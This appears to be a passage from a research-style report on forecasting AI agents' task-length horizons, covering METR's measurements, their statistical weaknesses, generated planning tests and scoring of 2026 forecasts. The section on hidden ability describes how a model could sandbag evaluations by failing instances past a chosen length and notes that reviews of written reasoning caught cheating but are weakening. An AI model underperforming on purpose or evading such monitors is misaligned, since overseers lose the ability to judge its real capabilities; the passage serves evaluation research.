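| 16 hours | 30% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

The same curve has a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. If β were 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 76 minutes. A single horizon therefore gives little information about how reliable a model is on shorter tasks.

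*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. They would be about a third as long if an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of every task, as in the pⁿ formula for puzzle errors. The larger gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

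The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it well.

### From under an hour to a working week

In March 2025, METR found that the longest time horizon among AI agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Part of the change came from revised estimates for the same models. An early GPT-4's horizon fell by 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

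The first four rows below are the January estimates. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last row includes that correction.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
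| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In November 2026, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), with new tests that include much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier record. At that rate, the 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when Astra was already in use.

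The update also added tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

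Reinforcement learning may explain much of this difference, since it works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Generated planning problems are among the easiest tasks to check, so a forecast based only on them could easily overestimate agents' competence at work that needs judgment.

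### Running out of long tasks

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite. Only 31 of its tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. None takes more than 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve beyond the data to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

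METR's technical note shows that better scores can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When the analyst replaced its results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The perfect scores made the curve start higher and fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR (2026) had described a related problem in January, when it noted that a model that improves on very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon because the formula has only two adjustable numbers.

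A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon to just over seven hours, mainly because the model did very well on five public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many overestimates, which would raise the best models' horizons. A rough correction reduced those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

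In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI at every task length. They reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data instead, and their model predicted held-out results better.

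Task difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes long and rose steadily with length elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons still follow an exponential trend under this analysis, but the doublings don't all represent equal improvements in ability. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size.

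The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

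If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the ratios between models stay the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error, and the public data can't rule this out.

### What a generator could add

Long tasks are scarce mostly because it is expensive to measure how long they take people. If four people each spend 40 hours on one task, METR has to pay for 160 hours of expert work to time it. A program can generate a thousand-step planning problem and check an agent's answer in moments.

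More instances also reduce statistical noise. If a model solves half of 31 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, it is about three. Running the same 31 tasks again helps less, because the model always solves some of them and always fails others.

Researchers can also vary one source of difficulty at a time, such as plan length or dead ends, and plot the failure rate for each. Of two models with the same overall score, one might have a success rate that falls steadily as plans get longer, while the other's drops sharply as soon as a task requires search. The first may need only better error-checking to complete longer tasks, but error-checking won't give the second the ability to search.

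Generating more instances of a planning problem doesn't necessarily add independent evidence. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) mentions a pilot with Tower of Hanoi problems that differed only in their labels. Most failures came from one systematic error, so extra instances mostly repeated the same test. A generator has to vary the structure of the problems to provide new information.

The same study points out that a number of steps can't simply be converted into human working time. A person can follow the Tower of Hanoi rule at perhaps one move a second, but may think for an hour before a single push in Sokoban. Researchers could time people on a sample of generated instances and fit a conversion, as METR does, but Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that they shouldn't assume the conversion is linear.

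### Making a forecast

A forecast from generated problems could work as follows:

1. Choose several domains with different demands, including some with new rules, and keep the rules private.
2. Test a series of models, with the same harness and token limit, on instances of increasing length. Fit a curve for each model and record its 50% and 80% lengths with their uncertainty.
3. Plot these lengths against release dates on a logarithmic scale, fit a trend, and publish a range of predictions for the next models.
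4. Test those models when they appear. A forecast that was made to fit past results has passed no test until then.
5. Give the same models real tasks, and check whether their puzzle results predict success better than their release dates or general benchmark scores do.

The last comparison is necessary because newer models are better at nearly everything. Puzzle scores and real-task scores will therefore both rise over time and correlate, even if the puzzle measures nothing relevant to the task.

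Extrapolation is the weakest step in forecasting this risk. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to METR's data, and they matched the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. Small differences in growth rate also compound quickly. METR reported doubling times of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, these rates give horizons of about 44, 83 and 206 hours a year later.

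The required reliability can matter even more. The hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Suppose a harmful project would take a person 40 hours. If the curve keeps its shape, the time until the model's horizon at the required reliability reaches 40 hours is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(40/current horizon in hours).

| Reliability the project needs | Doublings | Wait at 131 days each | Wait at 89 days each |
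|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 80% | 6.6 | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |

If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, these dates move by only about five months at the slower rate. Changing how reliable the agent must be can move them by more than a year. The reliability required depends on the threat. A thief who can easily try a thousand targets may need only a 1% success rate, whereas an agent that has to stay hidden for weeks may get just one chance.

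### Do benchmark scores predict real work?

General benchmark results can predict agents' performance on other benchmarks to some extent. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. They then used a two-step method that first predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. For the start of 2026, they forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that agents with simple harnesses would solve 54%.

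Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 a few weeks earlier, so the forecast for the best agents was close but slightly high. This is encouraging, but only for forecasts made less than a year ahead, on benchmarks that a program can score.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes ADeLe, a method that rates questions on 18 scales, such as the amount of reasoning or specialised knowledge they need, and estimates how high a demand each model can meet. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 63 tasks, and the resulting estimates predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than methods that used only the text of the questions.

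In an evaluation like ADeLe, generated planning problems could usefully measure a few demands, such as tracking a state or searching past dead ends, while other tests cover knowledge, perception and judgment. Neither study tested whether success on plans of hundreds of steps predicts success on long projects, so it is unclear how much measuring those demands would add to a forecast.

Data from inside AI companies are less encouraging. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's multi-hour research jobs. Results varied greatly with the kind of work, even at this one company. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

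In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on real research tasks. Faisal reports these as about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI had grown since June.

The comparison is rough because METR had not measured the same models, so Naam inferred their METR horizons from a general capability index. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, or described so vaguely that a skilled person would have failed more than 20% of the time. But a factor of 33 is much larger than the errors ErnestScribbler found in METR's horizons, so the difference in the kind of task probably explains much of the gap.

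Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on PDDL problems but poorly on MindTopo, which also suggests that good results on fully specified problems are a poor guide to how well an agent will do when it has to find out what the problem is.

### Training, harnesses and hidden ability

A developer can raise a score by training on the type of task in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that early METR results for tasks of two to four hours rested on only six samples, mostly cybersecurity contests. Descriptions of the tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar contests and lengthen its measured horizon without making it much better at other work. Generated tests have the same weakness, and keeping their rules private helps only until developers have seen enough of the problems to build similar ones.

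Differences between harnesses make trends harder to interpret. METR found only modest changes when it moved its tests to new software, whereas a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Testing every model in the same harness shows how the models themselves are improving. The best available harness is more relevant for estimating risk, because a capable attacker would use it. A forecaster should report results from both and say whether the agent can run programs. An agent with internet access could download a classical planner, and its puzzle score would then reflect its ability to use the right tool, which is useful in practice, rather than its ability to plan.

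A model might also hide what it can do. When METR assessed the risk of losing control of GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. Such reviews are becoming less reliable as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

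Generated problems make some kinds of cheating harder, because the validator accepts only a legal plan that reaches the goal, but they offer little protection against deliberate failure. A Blocksworld instance in PDDL is obviously a test, and a model could hide its ability by failing every instance beyond a chosen length. A sudden drop in its success rate might reveal this, but the model could also fail gradually more often as the problems get longer. A high score is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than a low one, because the model can get it only by finding valid plans.

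Planning scores don't measure what an agent will try to do. Two agents with the same scores could have very different goals, or differ in how persistently they pursue the goals they are given. Cohen and colleagues would reply that some training methods make dangerous goals likely once an agent can plan well enough. If they are right, a forecast of ability is close to a forecast of risk for agents trained in that way. For other agents, it mainly indicates when it would become practical to carry out a harmful goal, whether the agent's own or a user's.

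### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Cotra's predictions for 2026 are unusually easy to score. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

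METR's November result of about one working week is well above the median of the January forecast and close to the top of its range. It is also well below 100 hours, with a few weeks of the year left. Neither forecast can be scored precisely, because METR changed its tasks during the year and most of the human times for the new ones are estimates. Cotra's second guess was also about the true horizon, which she doubted METR could measure.

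A year earlier, the error had instead been to overestimate progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) described reasons to expect an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short that month, and the post concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced a target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it met that target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

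Commentators have reached conflicting conclusions about the accuracy of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. Naam calculates that the real tasks agents complete reliably are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted. Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because Naam looked at the length of tasks that OpenAI's and Google's agents can finish 80% of the time, while METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving.
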